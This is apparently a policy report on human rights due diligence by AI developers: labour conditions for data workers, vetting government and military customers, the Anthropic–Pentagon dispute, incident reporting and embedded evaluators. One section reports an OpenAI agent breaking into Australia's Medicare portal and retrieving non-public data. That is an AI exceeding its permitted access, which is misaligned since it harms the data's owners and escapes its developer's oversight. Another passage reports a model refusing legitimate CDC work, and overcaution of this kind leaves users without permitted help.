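The Kenyan results also show why a promise to pay the minimum wage may not be enough. After adjusting for hours, WageIndicator found that 94 per cent of the women and 72 per cent of the men earned at least the minimum for similar jobs. Yet only two in ten men and none of the women earned enough to cover both their living costs and work costs such as electricity and internet access.

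#### Contracts and surveillance

Many data workers have little job security. GIZ (2026), Germany's development agency, found that workers in Asia and Africa often have very short contracts or no written terms, while software monitors their keystrokes and errors. In the American survey, 31 per cent of workers had been suspended, and 88 per cent of those were not paid during the suspension.

DiPLab and Reversing.Works identified 16 tools that Outlier uses to monitor workers, including some that record biometric data or social media activity. They concluded that the tools send data to other companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, without proper notice or valid consent. If they are right, a developer may be receiving personal data about the workers whose conditions it is supposed to check. On 27 October 2026, the privacy group Noyb and others filed five complaints with data protection authorities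 in Italy, France, Austria and the Netherlands.

#### Psychological harm

Some data workers spend their days working with violent or sexual material. Of the Americans surveyed, 70 per cent had been asked to sign a consent form for sensitive content, and 11 per cent said they would be fired if they refused. Their employers offered no mental health support in 62 per cent of cases. AFP (2025) reports that content moderators for Meta in several countries have sued over psychological harm. Ephantus Kanyugi, vice-president of the Kenyan association, told AFP that labellers have to "zoom into the wounds of dead people" to outline them.

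Six in ten of the Kenyans surveyed found their work mentally exhausting. This is evidence of distress, but the survey had no medical diagnoses or comparison group, so it cannot show how much illness the work causes.

#### Hidden subcontractors

Silva's study for the Dutch research centre SOMO, *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, used public sources to identify 30 companies that supply data work to Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. The true number is probably higher, because developers rarely name these suppliers. In 2025, Amazon, Google and Meta refused to disclose which labelling services they used for their models.

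Each supplier may have subcontractors. GlobalLogic, which supplies workers for Google projects, employs some directly and hires others through at least seven staffing firms, according to AWU-CWA and TechEquity. People doing similar work may therefore have different pay and benefits. Even a complete list of companies may not identify the workers. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in European accounts for AI training platforms such as Outlier.

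Privacy International's *Humans in the AI loop* reports that workers are often not told whom they work for or what they are helping to build. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, describes workers in East Africa and South Asia who unknowingly labelled images for face recognition systems used to track and detain Russian dissidents. Because they had not been told the purpose of the work, they could not object to it.

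### How the companies respond

Scale AI told AFP that it warns workers about disturbing topics, lets them stop a task at any time and offers an anonymous support hotline. It also says it pays at least the local minimum wage. Appen, another large contractor, told SOMO that it had introduced new rates to ensure that it also pays at least the local minimum wage, and that people on sensitive projects can use its wellness services. These answers address some of the complaints, but a minimum wage for paid tasks does not cover unpaid waiting, and a worker paid by the task may lose money by stopping.

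Fairwork, a research project based in Oxford and Berlin, had assessed four of SOMO's 30 suppliers. All four scored below 5 out of 10, and only two guaranteed the minimum wage. Scale AI called parts of the evaluation "overly subjective". Fairwork also investigated Sama, a contractor in Nairobi whose staff helped train ChatGPT, and found unpaid overtime and excessive surveillance. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025) notes that Sama's managers engaged with these findings and promised improvements, though legal disputes continued.

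Amazon pointed SOMO to its supply chain standards, which require safe conditions and apply to all suppliers. Google has guidelines on sourcing data work. Microsoft has assessed its AI supply chain and identified low wages and unpaid labour as risks. Meta has argued that it was not responsible for the conditions of Kenyan workers employed by a contractor.

Meta's argument has limits under the OECD's standards. The OECD gives the example of a company that buys labelled medical images from a contractor whose workers suffer psychologically from the labelling. At first the buyer is only directly linked to the harm. If it keeps buying and does nothing, it may come to contribute to the harm, and would then share responsibility for remedy.

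### Finding out who does the work

A developer should start by asking each direct supplier who does the work, where, and through which subcontractors. The contract can require written approval before a supplier adds another tier of subcontractors, but a supplier may hide one to protect its margin. The developer can check the answers against invoices. For example, 200 full-time labellers working 160 hours each can supply about 32,000 hours a month. If a contractor reports that many labellers but invoices for 50,000 hours, that would mean heavy overtime, false billing or undisclosed workers.

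The developer then ranks the risks by severity. Child labour in an unsafe mine would normally rank above unpaid waiting time for data labellers, though labellers' exposure to videos of child abuse could rank close to the child labour. Companies can easily get the ranking wrong by including only the harms they already know about. If a developer has 50 reports on data work and none on mining, the difference may reflect where journalists have been able to go.

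Concentrating on a few large suppliers saves effort, as long as someone verifies what those suppliers check. For example, Amazon's cloud marketplace recommends data-labelling companies that it has screened for security. SOMO found no sign that this screening covers working conditions, so a start-up that relies on it may learn nothing about workers' pay.

### Contract terms and the price of labour

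A labelling contract should set a wage floor that covers time spent waiting, training and taking qualification tests. It should also limit daily exposure to disturbing material, let workers refuse such material without losing other work, and bind every subcontractor to the same terms. Confidentiality clauses need an exception for complaints. But a contractor that cannot afford these terms at the agreed price has a reason to sign and then ignore them.

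Suppose a developer pays a contractor 10 dollars for each hour of labelling. The contractor passes the work to a subcontractor, which passes it to a second subcontractor. All figures are illustrative.

| Company | Receives per hour | Keeps | Passes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor | $10.00 | 40%, or $4.00 | $6.00 |
| First subcontractor | $6.00 | 30%, or $1.80 | $4.20 |
| Second subcontractor | $4.20 | 25%, or $1.05 | $3.15 |

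The worker receives 3.15 dollars for each paid hour. Counting one unpaid hour of waiting for every four paid hours, the worker earns 3.15 × 4 ÷ 5 = 2.52 dollars an hour. The second subcontractor could not pay more than 4.20 dollars per paid hour without making a loss.

Suppose that a living wage is 4 dollars for every hour, including waiting. The worker would need 4 × 5 ÷ 4 = 5 dollars per paid hour. If each company kept its usual percentage, the developer would have to pay 5 ÷ (0.60 × 0.70 × 0.75) = 15.87 dollars, a rise of 59 per cent. If each company kept the same number of dollars, the price would be 5 + 4 + 1.80 + 1.05 = 11.85 dollars, a rise of less than 19 per cent. For 100,000 paid hours a year, the difference between the two prices is about 400,000 dollars. The developer should therefore write the wage into the contract as a separate amount that intermediaries must pass on in full.

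By the same arithmetic, price cuts are dangerous for workers. If the developer negotiates the price down to 9 dollars and the three companies keep the same margins in dollars, the developer saves 10 per cent, but the worker's pay falls by 32 per cent, to 2.15 dollars per paid hour.

Developers can negotiate hard because many contractors depend on them. SOMO found that a single client can account for 14 to 48 per cent of a labelling company's revenue, while the largest technology companies use several suppliers at once. This dependence also gives developers leverage to improve conditions. The OECD suggests rewarding good performance with long-term contracts and future orders, and asks companies to consider whether their purchasing practices prevent suppliers from meeting their standards.

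### Audits, complaints and shared schemes

An audit announced weeks ahead gives a factory time to send underage workers home and coach the rest. In a 2016 study of nearly 17,000 supplier audits, Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill found that auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid them. The buyer should therefore choose and pay the auditor, allow unannounced visits and arrange interviews with workers away from managers.

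Many data workers work from home, so auditors have no site to visit. But platforms usually log when workers sign in and which tasks they complete. An auditor could compare those logs with payments to find unpaid waiting time, and interview a random sample of workers from the full payroll. The platform should give the auditor only the data needed for this, or the audit will become another form of surveillance.

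Complaints can reveal what an audit misses, such as a manager who threatens workers after the auditor leaves. Workers who fear suspension will rarely use a hotline run by the contractor, and they cannot complain to the developer if they do not know which one they serve. The developer could put a link to an independent complaints service inside the labelling software, in the workers' languages, where subcontractors cannot easily hide it. Someone also has to check that workers who use it keep getting tasks.

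Shared schemes spare suppliers from answering the same questions for every customer. The Responsible Business Alliance, an electronics industry group, has a common audit programme and a code that bans recruitment fees. Data work has no scheme as established, though the Data Labelers Association planned a code of conduct for platforms in 2025. Industry schemes can settle on standards that their least willing members accept, and a developer may stop checking a supplier once it has a certificate. Giving worker organisations a vote on the standards and publishing audit results by supplier would reduce both problems.

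### When to leave a supplier

Under both OECD guidance and the Guiding Principles, companies should try to improve conditions at a supplier before they leave. Recent departures show how much workers can lose, although the developers did not present them as a response to abuse. More than 1,000 Kenyans lost their jobs when Meta ended its contract with Sama. Google, which had provided about 30 per cent of Appen's revenue, dropped the company in 2024, saying it wanted to improve efficiency. A year earlier, American workers on the Google project had won a rise from 10 to 14.50 dollars an hour. Appen cut at least 100 direct employees, and SOMO could not establish how many freelancers lost work.

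Before deciding to end a contract, a developer should set the supplier a deadline for specific improvements and consult workers, unless staying would put people in immediate danger. If it leaves, it should give several months' notice, make sure workers receive everything they are owed, and ask the next contractor to offer them jobs. It should also keep funding psychological care, because symptoms can appear after the work ends. Moving the contract to a cheaper city under the same terms would not solve the original problem.

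A frontier developer can hardly stop relying on TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most advanced AI chips. When a company stays with a supplier like this, the OECD recommends that it keep monitoring conditions and reconsider its decision to stay if circumstances change. The OECD also suggests that the company may benefit from explaining publicly why it has stayed.

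## Checking customers, including governments and armed forces

A customer can use a model to cause harm that its developer never intended. Under the Guiding Principles, a developer should examine its customers as well as its suppliers. Examining customers is called downstream due diligence. The EU's directive mostly leaves it out, so few companies have been legally required to do it.

Governments are the most difficult customers to check because they decide what is lawful in their own country, they can keep their use of a model secret, and a developer's home government also regulates the developer.

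### What a developer can do about a customer

Suppose a foreign interior ministry wants a model to search and summarise intercepted messages. Before agreeing, the developer should find out whose messages the ministry intercepts, which court authorises the interception, and how the ministry has treated journalists and opposition parties. It should also screen resellers, because the ministry could buy through a contractor. If the answers are poor, the developer can refuse, or sell the model only for a narrower purpose, such as translating public documents.

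The terms of use should list the prohibited uses. A clause that forbids only unlawful use offers little protection if the customer writes the law. The contract should also bind the ministry's contractors, require the ministry to report serious incidents, and specify when the developer may suspend the service. If it allows exceptions, it should specify who can grant them and how quickly.

Technical limits do not depend on the customer's honesty. A developer can train a model to refuse certain requests, filter its output or switch off a feature. But these limits can block legitimate work. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Anthropic's Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to arrange more suitable access.

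Monitoring can show whether the ministry keeps its promises, and automated tools can flag suspicious requests. The developer could avoid reading the intercepted messages itself by tracking the volume and type of requests and having an independent auditor examine a sample.

When a customer breaks the terms, the developer can suspend the feature involved, then the whole account, and finally end the contract. It should first consider who depends on the service, since cutting off a hospital could endanger patients. Shutting down a system for tracking dissidents would mostly protect people.

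### How leverage depends on delivery

| | Hosted service | Private installation | Released weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the model runs | Servers that the developer or its cloud partner controls | The customer's own secure systems | Anywhere |
| What the developer can see | Accounts, volumes and often requests, subject to privacy promises | What the customer chooses to report | Almost nothing |
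| Technical limits | The developer can change them at any time | They stay as delivered until the next version | Users can remove them |
| Suspension | Immediate | Depends on the customer's cooperation | Impossible |
| Main leverage left | Access to the service | Support and future versions | None after release, apart from suing over the licence |

Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security agencies, is an unusually well documented private installation because Anthropic's lawsuit against the US defence department put the details on record. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes Anthropic's limits on military use as purely contractual. After delivery, Anthropic cannot see the department's requests, change the model or shut it down. One safeguard gives each request a risk score, but Anthropic cannot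 read the scores and the safeguard cannot block anything.

A developer that plans a private installation should do most of its due diligence before delivery. It could ask for regular reports from an official in the customer's organisation who has a security clearance and does not answer to the unit using the model.

### What the UN Working Group found about governments as buyers

The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights based its 2025 report on consultations and more than 75 written submissions. It found that governments and businesses often know little about which AI systems they use or how those systems affect people. Governments have mostly studied the effects after harm occurred. Officials who buy AI have little time or expertise to question sellers' claims, and they have few large developers to choose from.

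One of its examples is SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting benefit fraud, which a court stopped in 2020. The Netherlands later set up a public register of government algorithms and a method for assessing their effects on fundamental rights. In Denmark, the data protection authority suspended a town's use of Google laptops and software in 2022, after the town had bought them for its primary schools. Checking how the software transferred children's data would have been easier before the purchase.

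People can often avoid a company that uses AI badly, but they can rarely do without the welfare office or the police. The Working Group makes more recommendations to states than to any other group, including these:

- Carry out due diligence throughout a system's life and require it of others. For a buyer, this starts before the purchase.
- Use purchasing to enforce human rights standards. Chile's standard tender terms ask AI suppliers for fairness measures, bias analyses and additional data protection.
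- Require clear documentation of a system's abilities, its limits and the origin of its data.
- Register publicly the AI systems that public bodies and private companies deploy.
- Tell people when AI affects their rights, and give them a way to seek redress.
- Make companies and public authorities carry the burden of proof when someone alleges harm.

OHCHR accepts that due diligence may require a state to prohibit some of its own uses of AI. The Working Group considers several uses incompatible with human rights, including mass surveillance, predictive policing, social scoring and real-time face recognition at a distance.

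These are all recommendations, and the report mainly concerns systems built for a single task. A register can describe what a benefit fraud tool does, but the public would learn almost nothing from an entry showing only that a ministry uses a general-purpose model, so the register should list each use separately.

#### Why buying is one of a state's strongest tools

A government can put human rights conditions into its next tender without waiting for a new law. The conditions can also bind foreign developers, who have to accept them to win the contract. A buyer can ask for test results that a regulator might need a court order to obtain, and can refuse to pay if the system fails. The US defence department and its cloud providers already test each new Claude model before approving it for operations.

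How much this achieves depends on how badly the developer wants the contract. A small company that sells only to welfare agencies would probably accept almost any condition, but a frontier developer can do without one city's business. Governments have more influence when several of them use the same terms. The same is true of companies, and the Working Group recommends that businesses combine their leverage over AI developers in this way.

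### Exemptions for national security

The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and the Council of Europe's AI convention has exemptions for national security and defence. The AI Act also lets police and migration authorities keep their high-risk systems out of the public part of the EU's database. The Working Group found that defence and intelligence agencies use AI "with minimal, if any, transparency".

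Human rights treaties have no general exemption of this kind. Under the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a state may suspend some rights in an emergency that threatens the life of the nation, but never the right to life. In war, the law of armed conflict largely determines which killings are lawful, and it forbids attacks on civilians. The Guiding Principles make no exception for companies that supply armies.

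Some secrecy is justified, since publishing how an army selects targets would help its enemies. This justifies exempting the army's supplier from publishing its assessment, but not from carrying one out. A law could instead require the supplier to give the assessment to an inspector or parliamentary committee with the necessary clearance.

### Anthropic and the US defence department

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the defence department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to 200 million dollars. Anthropic's terms for military customers had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn the department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept both prohibitions.

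Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave. He argued that AI enabled a kind of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He also offered to help the department move to another supplier.

Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth called these concerns "understandable" at a meeting on 24 February 2026, but said no supplier would have a veto over the department. The department also doubted that it could rely on Anthropic during operations. Under Secretary Emil Michael cited an Anthropic executive's questions to a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), press reports in the court record link the operation to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January.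 Anthropic called the episode a misunderstanding, and Amodei had told the department he did not object to that use. Michael also said Anthropic expected the department to call for permission whenever it needed an exception to one of the two limits.

Anthropic refused the new terms on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with it. In March the department formally labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts. The district court in California ruled on 27 August. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) on 25 September.

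| | District court in California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law applied | Covers sabotage or subversion by an "adversary" | Covers "any person" who may manipulate a product so that it fails to work |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for criticising it | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Anthropic's control over Claude | None over an installed model | It shapes each new version through training |
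| Chance to respond | Anthropic should have had one beforehand | A later one was enough |
| Result | Designation and wider bans unlawful | Exclusion from the department's supply chain stands |

The rulings conflict less than they seem to, because the D.C. Circuit applied a 2018 law with a broader definition of risk. But they disagree about the government's motive. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California pointed out that Michael told Amodei "we are very close here" in contract talks on 4 March, a day after the department formally declared Anthropic a security risk.

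On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, thinks the court will probably agree to rehear it, because it has reversed panels that sided with the government in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the department has been replacing Claude, and Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported in September that the move was nearly complete for classified work.

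#### What the rulings mean for due diligence

The appeals court accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but held that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as Bot Mutiny quotes it. On that reading, a developer could not defend itself by showing that its limits on use came from a careful human rights assessment. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law did not cover a contractor that openly enforces such limits. She warned that the company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the government's demands or risk the same label.

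Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary even though Congress had described the threats it had in mind. CCIA, a technology industry association that supported Anthropic in court, objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that contractors can no longer be sure what counts as a supply chain risk.

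The case also shows how much power a government has as a buyer. The agreement was worth at most 100 million dollars a year, a tiny share of Anthropic's revenue. But according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, Anthropic told the appeals court that cancelled contracts could cost it hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, because other customers might also leave. The Working Group wants governments to use purchasing to strengthen human rights safeguards, but in this case the government used it to remove them.

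Anthropic's two limits were also much narrower than human rights due diligence. The ban on mass surveillance protected only Americans, although people everywhere have a right to privacy. Anthropic's terms for the department allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. Under the Guiding Principles, the company would also have to consider the people those activities affect.

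### AI in the Iran war and the strike on Minab

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, the day after Trump's order. The order gave the defence department six months to phase out Claude, so the department could keep using it during the war. Fox News reports that the US military confirmed using "advanced AI tools" in the conflict and said that humans make the final decisions.

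Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven, a targeting system made by the software company Palantir, helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike in the war hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children.

Nobody has publicly established how the school became a target. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. In June, The Next Web reported that Amodei did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

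A thousand targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds, but that does not prove that anyone approved the strike on the school in haste, because many teams work at once and may have planned targets months earlier. An investigator would need to know how long someone spent on this target, what information that person had, and whether they could have stopped the strike. Türk's standard for human oversight similarly requires that a person be involved and have both time and authority.

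Amodei's answer is unsurprising from a developer that cannot see how a customer uses an installed model. But it means that Anthropic could not track its product's effects, which the Guiding Principles ask companies to do, in a setting where errors are deadly. Its ban on lethal autonomous warfare also would not have applied if a person approved the strike. A developer that sells to armed forces should therefore also set conditions for AI that recommends targets, such as a maximum age for the intelligence and a check against lists of schools and hospitals. It should require the customer to report any civilian deaths to which the model may have contributed.

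### Microsoft and the Israeli military

In August 2025 the Guardian, with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud service. Sources in the unit told the newspaper that the recordings had helped prepare air strikes. The Israeli military denied working with Microsoft to store or process data.

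Microsoft, whose terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians, commissioned a review by outside lawyers. On 25 September it announced that it had found evidence supporting parts of the report and had disabled some storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. It kept its other contracts with the Israeli military, including cybersecurity work. Employees who had protested against those contracts wanted it to end them all.

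Microsoft could switch off the service because it hosted it, whereas Anthropic cannot switch off an installed model. But Microsoft had not discovered the problem itself. In May 2025 it said it had found no evidence that its technology had been used to harm people in Gaza. Because of its privacy promises, it did not read the customer's files even during the later review, and relied on its own business records instead. Journalists with sources inside the unit therefore learned more than the company did. This is a good reason for developers to take outside complaints about military customers seriously.

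The decision may also have had little effect on the surveillance. According to the Guardian, the unit had already moved the recordings off Microsoft's servers after the August report and planned to use Amazon's cloud. Microsoft ended its own link to the harm, but the decision could protect the people under surveillance only if other cloud companies also refused to serve the unit.

### The national security argument and the replies

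Defenders of the Pentagon's position argue that an elected government should decide how to use force, because voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive, and that soldiers need to know their software will work. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that the California ruling gives too little weight to the uncertainty when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. Thayer also supported the government before the D.C. Circuit, where two judges stressed how unpredictable AI is and one called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Some also fear that limits on Western armies will favor rivals that accept none.

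Anthropic agreed that the government makes military decisions, and the California court accepted that the department may choose its own suppliers. Critics object to the punishment. An article on the legal site Just Security argues that a designation that pressures others not to deal with Anthropic is a legal sanction, not an operational judgment. It says courts should examine whether the penalty fits the risk the law addresses and whether the record supports the government's stated reason.

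Concern for reliability gives an army good reason to avoid software that might refuse an order in battle, but also reason to listen when the developer says that its model cannot yet distinguish targets dependably. Customers can plan around written limits they know in advance more easily than around a model's unexpected errors, although they cannot be sure what a developer will build into the next version.

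The democratic argument against letting companies restrict military uses is the hardest to answer. Türk objects to leaving a few companies to decide which risks everyone must accept, and that objection applies equally to a company that decides what an army may do. But permitting "all lawful uses" leaves the decision to the executive branch wherever the law is secret or doesn't cover a use. The public may not know what its government has agreed to. Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, describes records of the military's dealings with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI that The Intercept had to sue to obtain. Limits that a legislature set in public would have more authority than a company's terms or a minister's memo.

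### When the regulator is also the customer

Türk asks home states to make developers carry out due diligence. A developer that does it properly may conclude that its own government is the customer most likely to cause severe harm. Under the Guiding Principles, it should then use its leverage over that government. In the United States, a developer that does so now risks exclusion from defence contracts. Chinese developers have even less room to refuse, because a 2017 law requires organisations to support the state's intelligence work. Microsoft was in an easier position, since Israel could not shut it out of the American market.

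The government's roles as customer and regulator can also weaken the law itself. Officials who want unrestricted access to a model have little reason to support rules that would make its developer examine military use, and they may press for a broad exemption.

To reduce the conflict, legislators should assign the supervision of due diligence to a body that does not answer to the defence ministry and has staff cleared to read secret contracts. The law should let the government reject a supplier whose terms it dislikes, but forbid it to penalise the supplier's other business for limits that the supplier disclosed and adopted after a documented assessment. The law should also require the government to assess its own uses of AI, because a state that uses AI to select targets or monitor its population has a direct duty to respect human rights, whatever its supplier has agreed to.

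## Verifying, enforcing and giving remedy

A supervisor can act on a developer's due diligence only if it learns what happened inside the company. Its sources can range from public reports written by the developer to outsiders who work in the developer's offices.

### Public reports and audits

Customers and journalists can compare a public report with events only if the law specifies its contents: which assessments the company made, what harms it found, what it changed and how many complaints it received. IHRB went further, asking the UN Global Dialogue for requirements that companies disclose risks before deployment, undergo independent audits and let testers attack their systems in an organised way.

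New York City's experience shows how little an audit duty achieves without supervision. Since July 2023, employers in the city that use automated hiring tools have had to commission a yearly bias audit from an independent auditor and publish a summary. Lucas Wright and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers and found published audits from 18. The other 373 may not have broken the law, because it covers only tools that largely replace an employer's own judgment. Each employer decides whether its tool does so, and outsiders cannot check that decision. A regulator would need a register of which employers use which tools before it could tell whether an employer had skipped a required audit.

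### Incident reports and the Medicare breach

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI was using the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed.

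| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal and retrieves public and non-public data | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency notices the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability | 88 |
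| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator have been told | 92 |

OpenAI told the agency it had found no evidence that the agent reached records of individual patients. A law that requires reporting only when people are harmed might therefore not have covered this breach or the one at Hugging Face.

A reporting deadline would have shortened one of the delays. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after they become aware of it. If the five days ran from 12 August, OpenAI would have had to report by 17 August, 24 days earlier than it did. The deadline would not have shortened the first 54 days, because OpenAI found the incident only when it went back over billions of agent runs. A reporting law would therefore also need to require developers to review agents'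 activity within a fixed time.

The notice also has to reach somebody who can act on it. OpenAI wrote at 2.42 a.m. to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, and almost 36 hours passed before anyone at the agency saw the message. Governments should name a contact point that is staffed day and night. The law should also require companies to report an incident to the country where it happened. If OpenAI had owed a report only to its home government, Australia would have had to wait for the US government to pass it on.

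The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI-driven cyber incident* by the prime minister's department (PM&C) found both the timing and the method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It recommended that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". The government accepted all 18 recommendations. Reuters' headline, *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026), goes further than the review's wording. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) adds that ministers plan "significant penalties". Legislation is expected in 2027, so the planned reporting duty is not yet in force.

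### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, after the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised them "employee-like access". Anthropic explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers or competitors, so it wants evaluators to see the evidence and publish reasoned conclusions.

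In October, Anthropic began hosting evaluators from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that six METR staff have access comparable to an employee's and that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. OpenAI announced Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the assessors to delay publication. Three of the arrangements are public in some detail.

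| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Six people, employee-like | Six people for four months, within an agreed scope | Six weeks, a handful of models and selected evaluations |
| What the company can remove | Non-public information | Confidential information, including evidence, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
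| Other limits on publishing | No veto over conclusions | Information from employees needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| What the evaluator can still disclose | That Anthropic redacted something, and whether a finding depended on it | How redactions and refused confirmations limit its conclusions | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and the effect on its conclusions |

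A company's right to redact can limit outside verification even when the company cannot veto publication. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could publish their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove information that could speed up other developers. That may well be true, but readers have to trust METR's conclusions and Anthropic's explanation without seeing the redacted evidence.

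Outside review still produced a disagreement that readers would otherwise have missed. Anthropic had assessed the risks of using AI to automate its own research, and METR examined that assessment in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). The reviewers agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but they thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

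OpenAI's arrangements fall well short of what Altman promised. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards for such evaluations exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo says OpenAI narrowed its pilot, and that Nightingale researchers warn the limits could leave Apollo unable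 to reach a definite finding.

The assessors also differ in independence. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI and will give the full version of its report to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, says this looks much like contract work, though he welcomes the programme as a whole because OpenAI started it voluntarily.

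OpenAI's four assessors study whether its models misbehave and whether safeguards catch the misbehaviour. None has been asked to check how the models affect job applicants, welfare claimants or data labellers, so a government could not accept their reports as proof of human rights due diligence, though it could copy the method. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* calls for the conditions for credible evaluation to be standardised, codified and enforced, as Pielemeier notes. A statute could do this by having the regulator approve the evaluators, receive every report without redactions and decide disputes about what the public may read. Evaluators should choose whom to interview, and the law should protect employees who talk to them.

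### Four ways to enforce the duty

| Tool | Who starts it | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A regulator that can inspect and fine | The regulator, often after a complaint | Can demand records before anyone is hurt | Needs expert staff and political independence |
| Civil liability | An injured person, union or campaign group | Pays compensation, even if the government is reluctant to act | Slow, expensive and hard to prove |
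| Exclusion from public contracts | The government as buyer | Cheap to apply | Does little to companies that sell mainly to the public, and officials can misuse it |
| Personal duties on directors | A regulator or prosecutor | Reaches the people who approve a launch | May encourage them to collect paperwork that protects them |

Fines deter less than their maximum suggests because regulators do not catch every breach. Suppose a developer with a turnover of €10 billion can earn an extra €200 million by skipping an assessment and launching three months early. The EU's revised directive caps fines at 3 per cent of turnover, or €300 million in this case. If the regulator catches one breach in five, the expected fine is €60 million even at the cap, so the developer still profits. The chance of being caught would have to exceed two in three to make skipping the assessment unprofitable. A regulator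 that can delay the release can remove the extra €200 million, so this power may matter more than the size of the fine.

Under Germany's supply chain law, as parliament passed it in 2021, a company that receives a large enough fine can lose access to public contracts for up to three years. Because exclusion depends on a formal finding, officials cannot exclude a supplier merely because they dislike its terms. This also guards against the kind of dispute that Anthropic had with the US defence department.

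Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 offers a narrow model for personal liability. Senior managers can face prosecution if their company fails to give the regulator information it has demanded. A similar offence for hiding test results would be easier to prove than a general failure to respect human rights, and directors would know what to avoid.

### France's duty of vigilance law in court

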